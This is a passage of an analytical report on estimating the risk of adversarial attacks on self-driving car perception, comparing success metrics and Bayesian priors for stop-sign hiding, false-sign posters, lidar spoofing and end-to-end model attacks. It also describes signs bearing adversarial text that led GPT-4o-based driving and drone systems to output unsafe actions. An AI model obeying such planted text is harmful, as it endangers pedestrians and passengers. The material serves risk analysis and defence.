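# Estimating the risk of adversarial attacks on self-driving car perception, and how far the estimates depend on prior assumptions

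## Perception attacks and the parts of a risk estimate

A self-driving car observes the road through cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Machine-learning models turn the signals into a list of the objects, lanes and signs around the vehicle. The sensors and models together form the car's perception system. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the scene or the sensor signal to make that system err. The first paper on such attacks against driving systems, published in 2017, expressed doubt that they mattered. Successful physical demonstrations followed within a year, according to *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022).

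The danger an attack adds to traffic depends on how often somebody tries it, how often the attempt succeeds, how much a defence helps and how often someone gets hurt, so showing that the attack can work is not enough to estimate its risk. Data on these quantities are scarce, so analysts use probabilistic models, mostly Bayesian ones, which combine the observations with assumptions fixed beforehand. The fewer the observations, the more the estimate depends on those assumptions.

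### From sensor to steering wheel

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes autonomous driving as a sequence of perception, planning and control that turns sensor data into commands to the vehicle. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues wrote the study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and Joint Research Centre.

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the car's camera records an image, its lidar a three-dimensional cloud of points, and its radar a distance, a speed and an angle. Software filters and synchronises these signals and usually combines them into one picture, a step called fusion. For each frame, a detection model draws a new box around the pedestrian and attaches a label and a confidence score. Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object. Prediction extrapolates the object's path, planning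 chooses a trajectory for the car (here, slowing down), and control converts the trajectory into commands for the brakes, motor and steering.

Manufacturers differ in how many sensors feed this chain. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for the latest vehicles of the robotaxi company Waymo, and eight to eleven exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla. It also matters when the software fuses the sensor data. Early fusion merges the raw data, so a disturbance in one sensor's stream can spread into the combined data before it is checked. Late fusion compares finished detections, which makes cross-checking easier but loses some of the benefit of analyzing all the data jointly.

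Each stage relies on the output of the one before, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK*, so a detection error can lead to a sudden stop or a collision. The error may also have no effect on the driving, because tracking can compensate for an occasional missed detection and a second sensor may register what the first one missed. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe an attacker who uses laser pulses to make a lidar register a car that does not exist. To cause hard braking directly, the fake car would have to appear very close, and faking an object within five metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. It is more practical to fake a moving car at medium distance over many frames. Tracking then treats it as a vehicle, prediction extends its path until it conflicts with the self-driving car's path, and the planner brakes. Wrong outputs from the perception model (component-level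 success) should therefore be counted separately from wrong manoeuvres by the whole vehicle (system-level success).

Some newer designs do not have these separate stages. Shen and colleagues found in 2022 that industry used the modular chain almost exclusively, but researchers now also test driving systems that use vision-language models, which process images and text together. In one experiment in *CHAI* (2025), such a system initially output a decision to brake because of possible conflicts with pedestrians and other vehicles. When a sign with adversarial text was in the camera's view, the output changed to a left turn, although pedestrians were crossing.

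### Where an attacker can interfere

An attacker without access to the car's computers can still change the car's surroundings or aim a signal at one of its sensors. We use "perception attacks" here to mean only these two kinds of attack. Shen and colleagues distinguish them from attacks that require internal access, such as malicious software or tampering with training data. In their survey, 63% of attacks worked through the surroundings, 28% through a sensor and 11% through internal access, with a few attacks in more than one category.

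The surveys by Khan and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues describe a handful of physical carriers.

| Carrier | Main target | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Printed images, patches, shaped or reflective objects | Camera; some objects also affect lidar and radar | Alters how a surface or shape appears to the detection model |
| Projected, reflected or infrared light | Camera | Adds a false pattern or obscures a real one |
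| Laser | Lidar, camera | Adds or removes lidar points; distorts the image |
| Sound | Camera stabiliser, motion sensors | Blurs the image or fakes a movement |
| Electromagnetic interference | Lidar, motion sensors | Corrupts the readings or shuts the sensor down |
| Radio signals | Radar | Creates false objects or masks real ones |

Attacks also differ in the error they aim to cause. A hiding attack removes a real object from the list of detections. Gupta and Passerone cite a pattern resembling a QR code that kept infrared detectors from detecting the pedestrian behind it. An appearing attack adds an object that is not there. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) presents posters, styled to look like ordinary road surface, that cause camera-based models to report an obstacle where the road is empty. A misclassifying attack leaves the object on the list but gives it the wrong label.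 Researchers cited by Gupta and Passerone used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the model classified it as an 80 km/h sign. Khan and colleagues also record attacks that shift the perceived position of a tracked object and others that slow perception down.

These goals lead to different accidents. Hiding a pedestrian from the car endangers the pedestrian, while a phantom obstacle mostly endangers whoever is driving behind. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability an attacker needs as low for cameras, where a printed patch is enough, medium for lidar, and medium to high for radar. We can reasonably expect more attempts at easier attacks, but these ratings don't measure how often people try.

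### Why rarity in normal driving is no protection

Perception also fails without an attacker, such as in fog, in glare, or when the car encounters an oddly loaded truck. Engineers can estimate how often these conditions occur on the road. Conditions that occur once in a billion miles add little to the total risk.

That reasoning does not hold for attacks. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) argues that adversaries act strategically and not by chance, so a disturbance can no longer be treated as a rare corner case once someone has discovered that it works. An attacker can take a pattern that would never appear on a road by accident and place it at a busy junction, where every passing car will encounter it.

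The group, at the US research organisation MITRE, proposes instead to measure how hard it is to find a working attack against a particular protection. In their simulation, a search algorithm varied the look and placement of an altered stop sign to try to get it past a protection that cross-checks two detection models against a map. After 150 iterations, at about an hour per simulation, it had found nothing that made the vehicle behave unsafely. This is evidence that the protection works, but only against a search of that kind and length; a more efficient search might have succeeded. In a risk estimate, how often people attempt an attack and how often the attempt works replace the natural frequency of the bad case.

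### The risk figure

The risk figure R is the expected number of injury crashes caused by attacks per million vehicle-miles:

R = λ × s × (1 − d) × h

| Factor | Meaning | Unit | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, attempt rate | Attacks that people try | Attempts per million vehicle-miles | 0.1 |
| s, success probability | Chance that one attempt achieves system-level success when no added defence is present | Successes per attempt, from 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
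| 1 − d, where d is defence effectiveness | Share of otherwise successful attacks that the defence fails to stop | Fraction, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| h, harm probability | Chance that a system-level success ends in an injury crash | Injury crashes per success, from 0 to 1 | 0.1 |

With these values, R = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001 injury crashes per million miles, or one per billion miles (own calculation; all four inputs are illustrative). Multiplying attempts per million miles by successes per attempt gives successes per million miles. The defence removes a fraction of these, and multiplying the remainder by h gives injury crashes per million miles.

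Waymo publishes crash rates in the same unit. Through June 2026, its driverless cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for a human-driver benchmark. Over the company's 271.3 million driverless miles, the illustrative attack factors would imply about 27 attempts and 0.27 injury crashes, compared with about 180 injury crashes from all causes (own calculation, using Waymo's measured rate and mileage). A risk that small could exist without being detectable in the totals, so the overall crash rate gives only a very loose upper bound on R for the miles already driven.

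R should be compared with a figure that counts the same outcome. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports rates from an independent study of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, but these rates are not limited to crashes with injuries.

### What the product leaves out

Multiplying four average values gives the average risk only if the factors vary independently, and there are good reasons to think they do not. Suppose two situations are equally probable. In one, working attacks are scarce and hard to carry out, with λ = 0.02 and s = 0.05. In the other, somebody has published an easy method, and λ = 0.18 and s = 0.35. The average of λ is then 0.1 and the average of s is 0.2, as in the table, and the product of these averages is 0.02. But the average of the two products is (0.001 + 0.063) / 2 = 0.032. This makes R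 60% higher, at 0.0016, although the average of each factor is unchanged (own calculation; illustrative inputs).

The defence term has a similar weakness, because an attacker who knows of a defence can design the attack around it. This lowers d for the most skilled attempts. Molina-Markham and colleagues warn that a defence may look better on a fixed set of tests even though an adversary could more easily find new cases that defeat it. Harm also depends on the attacker, who chooses the place and time of the attack as well as the pattern.

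The formula also assumes that each attempt meets one vehicle, which is true of a laser aimed at a passing car but not of a poster on the road. If 1,000 cars drive over the poster, the analyst must either count 1,000 attempts or multiply the result of one attempt by 1,000. Doing neither understates R by a factor of 1,000. Even if the average is right, the spread can be wrong, because cars in one fleet run the same software and an attack that deceives one will often deceive the next. If each of the 1,000 cars had an independent 1% chance of failing, about ten would fail, and there would almost certainly be at least one failure. If instead the poster had a 1% chance of defeating the shared software, either all 1,000 would fail or none would. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases (own calculation; illustrative inputs), but an operator would want to prepare for them quite differently.

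### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Nobody knows the four factors exactly, so Bayesian statistics expresses what is known about each one as a probability distribution over its possible values. The prior is the distribution before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior, which can serve as the prior for the next batch of data.

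Molina-Markham and colleagues tested a protection that estimates the probability of an attacker from how closely two detection models agree. They derived the distribution of agreement in normal conditions from 45 simulated drives without an attacker. For drives with an attacker, they simply assumed that every degree of agreement was equally probable. When new readings fit the attack assumption better, the posterior probability of an attacker rises and the protection raises an alert. Its alerts therefore depend on a guess about attackers as well as on simulation.

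For a proportion such as s, the usual prior is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) covers the values from 0 to 1, with a density proportional to s^(a−1) × (1 − s)^(b−1) and a mean of a / (a + b). If n independent trials bring k successes, the likelihood is proportional to s^k × (1 − s)^(n−k). Multiplying the two only adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a Beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

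The prior behaves like a set of earlier trials with a successes and b failures. After k successes in n new trials, the posterior mean, (a + k) / (a + b + n), is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed success rate. The prior mean has weight (a + b) / (a + b + n).

Two hypothetical analysts start from different priors for the probability that an attack succeeds. One uses Beta(1, 1), which treats all success probabilities as equally likely. The other doubts that such attacks work on real vehicles and uses Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. Both then see attacks succeed in 60% of trials (own calculation; illustrative data).

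| Trials | Posterior mean from Beta(1, 1) | 95% interval | Posterior mean from Beta(1, 9) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 5 | 0.57 | 0.22 to 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.51 |
| 3,000 successes in 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.61 |

After five trials, the first analyst's estimate is more than twice the second's, and R would differ by the same factor. The doubter's prior still carries two thirds of the weight, because it counts as ten imagined trials against five real ones. After 5,000 trials it carries 0.2%, and the disagreement has vanished. Physical tests of attacks on vehicles tend to have few trials, as in the first row, because they need closed tracks, safety drivers and costly instruments. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only 15 include any real-world testing.

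The attempt rate λ is a rate of events, not a proportion, so it can exceed 1. The standard prior for such a rate is the Gamma distribution. Gamma(α, β) has a density proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ) and a mean of α / β, and it behaves like α events already seen over β million miles. The matching likelihood is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events at a constant rate. Waymo uses it to put intervals around its crash rates. After k known attempts over T million miles, Gamma(α, β) becomes Gamma(α + k, β + T).

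Even after a large amount of driving, the estimated attack rate can depend heavily on the prior. The priors Gamma(1, 10) and Gamma(0.1, 1) both have a mean of 0.1 attempts per million miles. After 90 million miles with no attempts, the first gives a posterior mean of 0.01 and the second 0.0011, a ninefold difference. With 30 attempts over the same distance, the means would be 0.31 and 0.33 (own calculation; illustrative data). The choice of prior matters less as more attempts are observed, but there may be very few attacks on cars in traffic to observe.

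A computer combines the separate posteriors into a distribution for R by drawing one value for each factor, multiplying the values, and repeating this many thousands of times. When two factors depend on each other, as attempts and success did in the example of the published method, the computer has to draw them jointly, and the analyst must also choose a prior for how strongly they are linked.

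## What counts as a successful attack

Most papers on attacks report a "success rate", which is usually the component-level rate, meaning the share of video frames in which the detection model gives a wrong output. The success probability s concerns the whole vehicle, so using that share as s can overstate the risk tenfold or more. For attacks that make a false sign appear, it can also understate the risk.

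### One altered stop sign, five success rates

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with published adversarial patterns and filmed them beside a road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They ran the videos through several detection models and recorded how often each model missed the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then simulated a car driving towards a stop sign and discarded detections at the measured miss rates, so the tracking, planning and control software received roughly the detections it would have received on the road.

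One of the patterns came from an attack method called RP2 and targeted YOLO v2, an older detection model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists the same miss rates by distance for this attack and model, and derives two more figures from them. Together the two papers give five figures for how well the attack works.

| What is counted | Result |
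|---|---|
| Frames in which the model missed the sign, 4 to 45 m | 71.2% |
| The same, up to 30 m | 56.8% |
| The same, only at distances where a detection still affects braking | 33.1% |
| Estimated chance of hiding the sign during the whole approach | 6.6% |
| Simulated runs at 25 mph in which the car ran the stop sign | 0 of 10 |

With the other three factors at their illustrative values, the success rate in the first row gives 3.6 injury crashes per billion miles, and the rate in the fourth row gives 0.33 (own calculation, with success rates based on measurements). The last row would give zero, but ten runs are too few to establish that the risk is zero.

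Even as a component-level figure, 71.2% is a poor measure of the attack's effect. YOLO v2 also failed to detect the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, where five of the nine distance bands lie. Scored the same way, an unaltered stop sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4% (own calculation from the measured detection rates), so the pattern added about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the model detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

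### Why the simulated car still stopped

The 2023 study covered five pairs of attack and detector. Averaged over all distances, component-level success ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. Each pair went through ten simulated runs at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs. The car did not cross the stop line in any run.

An attack can hide a stop sign from the detection model in many frames and still fail to make the car run it, because the car also tracks objects across frames. The tracker registers an object after the model has detected it in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after several consecutive misses. To succeed, an attack has to keep the sign out of the tracker's list until the car is too close to stop, which at 30 mph was about 15 metres. One attack, SIB, hid the sign completely from the model YOLO v3 beyond 25 metres, but the model still detected it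 in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker therefore registered the sign in time, and the car braked.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attack methods to account for the whole vehicle, focusing on the distances at which a detection can still change the braking decision. The table covers only speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. FTE is another published attack method.

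| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original | Frames missed, redesigned | Runs with a violation, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

Violations rose from zero to about 70% on average (the 10% figure needed one further refinement of the pattern). Component-level success rose far less, going from 41% to 62% against YOLO v5, while violations at 35 mph went from no runs to every run. The relation between the two levels resembles a threshold, so no fixed factor can convert one into the other.

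The original violation rate of zero also depends on how the car's software is set up. When the researchers varied the tracker and the braking strength at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average. The rate reached 50% with gentle braking and a tracker that drops an object after five missed frames. With hard braking, it stayed at zero under all three tracker settings.

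In the same study, attacks on pedestrian detection were more effective than attacks on stop sign detection. The study simulated an older attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide its wearer. The original version led to a collision in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and a redesigned version led to one in 82%. The comparison does not include a collision rate for a plain T-shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened anyway. Still, given this result, we cannot conclude that component-level attacks generally fail against a complete driving system.

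### Tests on commercial cars

The simulations assume an attacker who knows the car's detection model. Manufacturers keep their models secret, so a real attacker would more likely design a pattern against a public model and hope that it also works on the car. Researchers call this a transfer attack. Wang and colleagues tested transfer attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, and presented their results at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025.

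Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs, with one car doing both, which makes five functions to attack. Three attack methods (RP2, SIB and FTE), each designed against two public models, bring the total to 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked in all three runs of the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while transfer attacks in the original papers averaged 51.6%, nearly eight times as high. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car. The success rate was 33% for that function and zero for the other four, so the overall average describes none of the cars well. An analyst can use Bayesian estimation to decide how to treat two successes in 30, or none in 30.

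Ranking the methods by their published transfer rates gives the wrong order. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8% in its original paper, but failed on every car. The two combinations that worked used RP2 and SIB, which had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%.

"Success" here meant that the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. This criterion is stricter than an error in a single frame but weaker than system-level success as defined for s, because no car had to stop by itself. The 6.67% therefore describes sign recognition as a whole. The chance of a wrong manoeuvre could be lower, since a driver may see the sign anyway and a robotaxi may have it on its map.

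The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That seems generous, because the estimate counts all sales of five brands even though they tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and other models of the same brand may run different software.

### Sign memory

One possible reason for the low success rate is that some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears. Wang and colleagues placed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars treated the sign as present until they had passed its position, however long that took. Ordinary object tracking keeps an undetected object for about three seconds at most.

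Because of this sign memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment of the approach at which the car could store the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its per-frame success rate is 50%, but it would always fail to hide a sign and always succeed in making a false one appear.

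The study turns this into two metrics, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing attacks. Let L be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed, and t the shortest time it needs to store a sign. The approach then contains m = L / (v × t) detection moments. The researchers measure the per-frame success rate f in n distance bands of equal length and calculate:

SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

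SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

If f is the same in every band, these reduce to f^m and 1 − (1 − f)^m. If f is 0.5 and there are five moments, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%.

The metrics reverse some earlier judgments about existing attacks. Against the model it was designed for, SIB had a per-frame success rate of 87.1% for hiding a sign, roughly three times its rate for making one appear. When sign memory is included, its success rate falls to 45.1% for hiding and rises to 87.6% for appearing. For transfer attacks on six public models, average hiding success drops from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the result on the commercial cars. The metrics also change which improvements seem worthwhile. One refinement to an appearing attack raised its per-frame success rate by 22 percentage points but raised its SysAA only from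 98.2% to 100%.

### How far the moments depend on each other

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the detection moments are independent. Light, viewing angle and print quality stay much the same during an approach, so a pattern that works at one moment will probably work at the next. With full correlation, every later moment has the same result as the first. The table compares independence with full correlation for ten moments, calculated for this report from illustrative inputs.

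| Attack | Success per moment | Independent moments | Fully correlated moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real sign | 0.9 | 35% | 90% |
| Making a false sign appear | 0.1 | 65% | 10% |

If the moments are independent, the appearing attack, which works one time in ten at each moment, is nearly twice as likely to succeed overall as the hiding attack, which works nine times in ten. If they are fully correlated, memory makes no difference and the per-moment rates apply unchanged. If half of all approaches were independent and half fully correlated, hiding would succeed 62% of the time and appearing 38%. A risk model that includes sign memory therefore needs an assumption about correlation, which the per-frame averages published in most papers do not measure.

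The storage time t matters just as much. At 30 mph a car covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. If the car needs a full second to store a sign, an attack with a 0.9 chance per moment hides the sign in 79% of approaches. The figure falls to 62% if half a second is enough, and to 0.9% if a single frame of 0.05 seconds is enough (own calculation with illustrative inputs, assuming independent moments). The experiments showed that one second suffices but did not find the minimum, so the researchers averaged their metrics over values from 0.05 to 1 second. At the short end of that range, the formula treats nearly identical consecutive images as independent trials, which is implausible and probably makes SysHA underestimate the attacker's chances.

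The tests on real cars support the same conclusion. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, or 13 one-second moments. An attack with an independent 0.9 chance of hiding the sign at each moment would hide it throughout 25% of approaches, and would succeed in three approaches out of three less than 2% of the time (own calculation; measured speed, other inputs illustrative). Yet two combinations succeeded in all three. Either those patterns worked almost perfectly at every moment or the results at different moments were strongly correlated. The low speed also gave the cars more chances to register the sign than they would have in traffic, so the tests may understate how well hiding works at 30 mph.

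Sign memory cannot fully explain the 28 failures, because the one car without it recognised the stop sign in all its attack runs, and the car on which two of the attacks succeeded had it. Whether a pattern transfers from a public model to a particular car's software evidently matters at least as much.

### A later test with false signs

The commercial-car tests covered only hiding attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested the opposite, using posters that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detection model identifies as traffic signs. On two production cars from leading brands, the posters made false signs appear with a 97% success rate across two sign types and several positions.

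Sign memory would produce a gap in the same direction as the one between 97% and 6.67%, but the patterns and the cars also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of memory. It is still a good reason not to use 6.67% for every attack on sign recognition. An analyst needs one value of s for attacks that hide signs and another for attacks that create false ones.

Ma and colleagues also report per-frame success rates on a public model, which averaged 83.3% in outdoor tests and were lowest, at 47.8%, for the false stop sign at night. They argue that sign memory can raise this to 100% for sign recognition as a whole. Over five independent moments, the chance of at least one success would be 96%, but if the moments were fully correlated it would stay at 48% (own calculation from the measured per-frame rate and an illustrative number of moments). The attack was much less effective at longer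 distances, so an approaching car would probably reach a point where it works. The 100% claim is plausible, but it was inferred rather than measured on a car at night.

The study measured the vehicle's behaviour in simulation, where the false stop sign caused unnecessary emergency stops in 100% of cases and the earlier attacks used for comparison caused none.

### Driving systems that read text

*CHAI* tested signs bearing adversarial text on DriveLM, a driving system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about six camera images and derives an action from the answers. The attack counted as successful on an image if the model output the action the attacker wanted, which happened on 81.8% of the images with GPT-4o as the model. A driving decision is closer to behaviour than a missed detection is, but no car moved, so this is component-level success.

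The study also measured how often the models gave the attacker's answer without any attack. On images that were not used to design the signs, GPT-4o did so in 2.1% of cases, compared with 81.9% under attack. For the open model InternVL, the figures were 33.1% and 51.3%, so nearly two thirds of its apparent success rate occurred without an attack. To estimate the effect of the attack, an analyst should subtract this baseline, as with the stop signs that YOLO v2 could not detect anyway.

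In a physical test, the researchers placed printed signs in front of a small robot car while another blocked its path. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed for 88% to 93% of the photographs with a sign and 4% of those without. The researchers again scored the command, not whether the cars collided. The model's decisions steered a vehicle in only one simulation, in which a drone landed on an unsafe roof in 92% of runs with the sign and in none without it. This is system-level success, but a drone choosing between two roofs is weak evidence about the value of s for a car that also has maps, lidar and an emergency brake.

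*ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models that reason before they act, uses two definitions of success. In open-loop tests, where the model's output does not affect what it sees next, an attack counts as successful if any one of N attempted changes to the input reaches the target. As in the false sign example, if each change had an independent 5% chance, 20 of them would give a success rate of 64% (own calculation; illustrative inputs). That might be the right figure for an attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the model, but an attacker who gets a single try on the road would have a 5% chance.

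In closed-loop tests, the model's decisions move the simulated car, which changes the next image. These runs drift from the reference path even without an attack, so *ReasonBreak* subtracts the deviation of an unattacked run and counts an attack as successful only if the average excess stays above a threshold for several consecutive steps. This is a much better basis for s, but the result still depends on where the threshold is set and whether crossing it would be dangerous.

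### End-to-end driving models

End-to-end models turn sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. They leave no separate list of detected objects to score, so researchers have to judge the driving itself. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the driving simulator CARLA. They altered the camera images to imitate blur from sound waves, electromagnetic interference and digitally inserted ghost objects. In the worst case, the driving score fell by more than 99%.

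That is a system-level result, but it is not a probability. The score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction, by half for hitting a pedestrian and by 30% for running a red light. Very different events can produce similar scores. Under continuous blur, Transfuser completed 65% of the route with a penalty factor of 0.0019, about what nine collisions with pedestrians would produce (own calculation), and scored 0.13. Under strong, continuous interference, it committed no infractions but completed only 0.26% of the route, so it scored 0.26.

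The scores are also noisy. All the attack tests used a single route of 1,130 metres. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but scored a perfect 100 in three of nine interference settings. Stronger interference did not consistently lead to worse driving. The results show that these models can fail badly when their camera images are disturbed, but a 99% drop in score does not mean that s is 0.99. Estimating s would require repeating each setting many times and comparing how often a specified dangerous event occurs with and without the attack. The detector proposed in the same paper would affect the risk figure separately, through d.

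Other work reports the events separately. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists collisions, departures from the road and blocked vehicles alongside route completion, so a reader can tell a stalled car from one steered off the road. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) applies CARLA's driving metrics to three driving agents and two attack goals, stopping the car and steering it. Such comparisons matter for s because an attack that succeeds against one agent may not work on another.

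### Stereo depth

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing the images from two lenses. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) found that simple repeating patterns can distort this comparison. With one commercial camera, the patterns made obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. These component-level results measure the size of the error, not how often it occurs.

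The study also tested the attack at the system level. In a real-world driving setting, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework, and simulations showed that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. A false obstacle close ahead needs to last only long enough for the brakes to respond, whereas hiding a stop sign for half a second would rarely be enough, because the car has the whole approach to detect it. The demonstration shows that s is above zero for the framework tested, but estimating s would also require a count of failed attempts.

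## Estimating the success rate from few trials

Two experiments on attacks that hide traffic signs did count failed attacks. In the tests on commercial cars, 2 of 30 combinations of attack, public model, sign and car succeeded. The earlier simulations tested each pair of attack and detector 30 times, and the car never crossed the stop line. The raw rates of 6.7% and 0% are poor estimates of the success probability s, because one more success would change either considerably. With so few trials, the prior has a large effect on a Bayesian estimate. The commercial tests also counted missing sign displays rather than wrong manoeuvres, so their success rate is only a proxy for s.

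### Five priors and two counts

The table shows the result of updating five Beta priors with each count, assuming for now that the trials are independent. The last column gives the value that s is below with 95% probability. We calculated these values from measured counts and assumed priors.

| Prior | Mean after 2 in 30 | 95% interval | Mean after 0 in 30 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
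| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 9.4% | 2.0% to 21% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 8.1% | 1.4% to 20% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Published rate of 51.6%, weighted as 10 trials | 18% | 8% to 31% | 13% | 22% |
| Published rate of 51.6%, weighted as 30 trials | 29% | 18% to 41% | 26% | 35% |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 99) | 2.3% | 0.5% to 5.5% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

After two successes, the posterior mean ranges from 2.3% to 29%, depending on the prior. With the other three factors at their illustrative values, R would range from 0.12 to 1.5 injury crashes per billion miles. The sceptic's interval ends at 5.5% and the interval from the heavier published-rate prior starts at 18%, so two analysts with these priors would get intervals that don't overlap from the same data.

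Each prior is an assumption about how often attacks succeed in general. The uniform prior counts as two imagined trials and gives even odds that most attempts succeed. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, counts as one imagined trial. It gives a 20% chance that s is below 10% and another 20% that it is above 90%, twice as much at each end as the uniform prior. The published-rate priors start from the average transfer rate in the original attack papers. Weighting that average as 10 trials gives a 95% probability that s lies between 22% and 80%. The sceptical prior gives only a 0.6% chance that s exceeds 5%. Even the uniform and Jeffreys priors are "not really uninformative", as *Statistical analysis of event classification in experimental data* (2023) points out, because they assign a definite probability to every interval.

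One way to test a prior is to check how well it would have predicted the data. Under the published-rate prior, two or fewer successes would occur in about one in 12,000 such experiments if the prior has the weight of 30 trials, and in about one in 350 if it has the weight of 10. Under the sceptic's prior, two or more successes would occur in 5% of experiments (own calculation, assuming independent trials). The commercial tests are therefore strong evidence against a firm belief in the published average, but only weak evidence against the sceptic's prior.

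### When nothing succeeds

The textbook interval for a proportion is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 2 successes in 30 it runs from −2.3% to 15.6%, which includes impossible negative rates, and for 0 in 30 it contains only 0%, although 30 failures don't prove that the attack can never work (own calculation; measured counts). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe both faults in small tests of language models, where the arithmetic is the same. They simulated tests with known success rates and checked how often each type of interval contained the true value. At 100 trials, the textbook 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer trials it did so less often. Bayesian intervals from a uniform Beta prior did well at every sample size. The simulation somewhat favoured that prior because it also drew the true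 rates uniformly, but in further tests with other true rates the Bayesian intervals still generally matched or beat the textbook ones.

The same problem affects the individual combinations in the commercial tests. All three drives agreed in every combination, so the variance was zero and Wang and colleagues could not compute a significance level for any single one. A Beta posterior can still be computed. With a uniform prior, no successes in three drives give a mean of 20% and an interval reaching 60%, while three successes give a mean of 80% and an interval starting at 40% (own calculation). More drives would narrow these intervals, but three drives past each of the test signs already took over two hours per car. Wang and colleagues estimated that 30 would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change too much for a fair comparison.

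Some analysts use the Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), to avoid adding any imagined trials. This prior is improper because its density, proportional to 1 / (s × (1 − s)), has an infinite total area. After 2 successes in 30, it still gives a valid posterior, Beta(2, 28), with a mean equal to the raw rate of 6.7%. After 0 in 30, the posterior density would be proportional to (1 − s)^29 / s, which has infinite area near zero and so cannot be rescaled to give a total probability of one. Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020), in *Classifier uncertainty*, reject the Haldane prior for this reason. They prefer the uniform prior, although they call its two imagined observations a questionable assumption in small samples.

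Replacing the zeros with a very small number does not help, because the estimate then depends almost entirely on which number the analyst chooses. After 0 successes in 30 trials, Beta(0.01, 0.01) gives a mean of 0.03% and Beta(0.001, 0.001) gives 0.003% (own calculation). Such priors are also not neutral, since they can approach a distribution with half its probability at exactly 0 and half at exactly 1, as *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) describes.

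The uniform prior's 9.2% upper bound is sensible, but it accounts only for the kind of variation included in the simulation. Wang and colleagues varied the car's starting position and which detections the simulator randomly discarded between runs, but they kept the printed pattern, the measured miss rates and the software the same. With other tracker and braking settings, one of these attacks succeeded in 50% of its runs.

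### Thirty combinations on four cars

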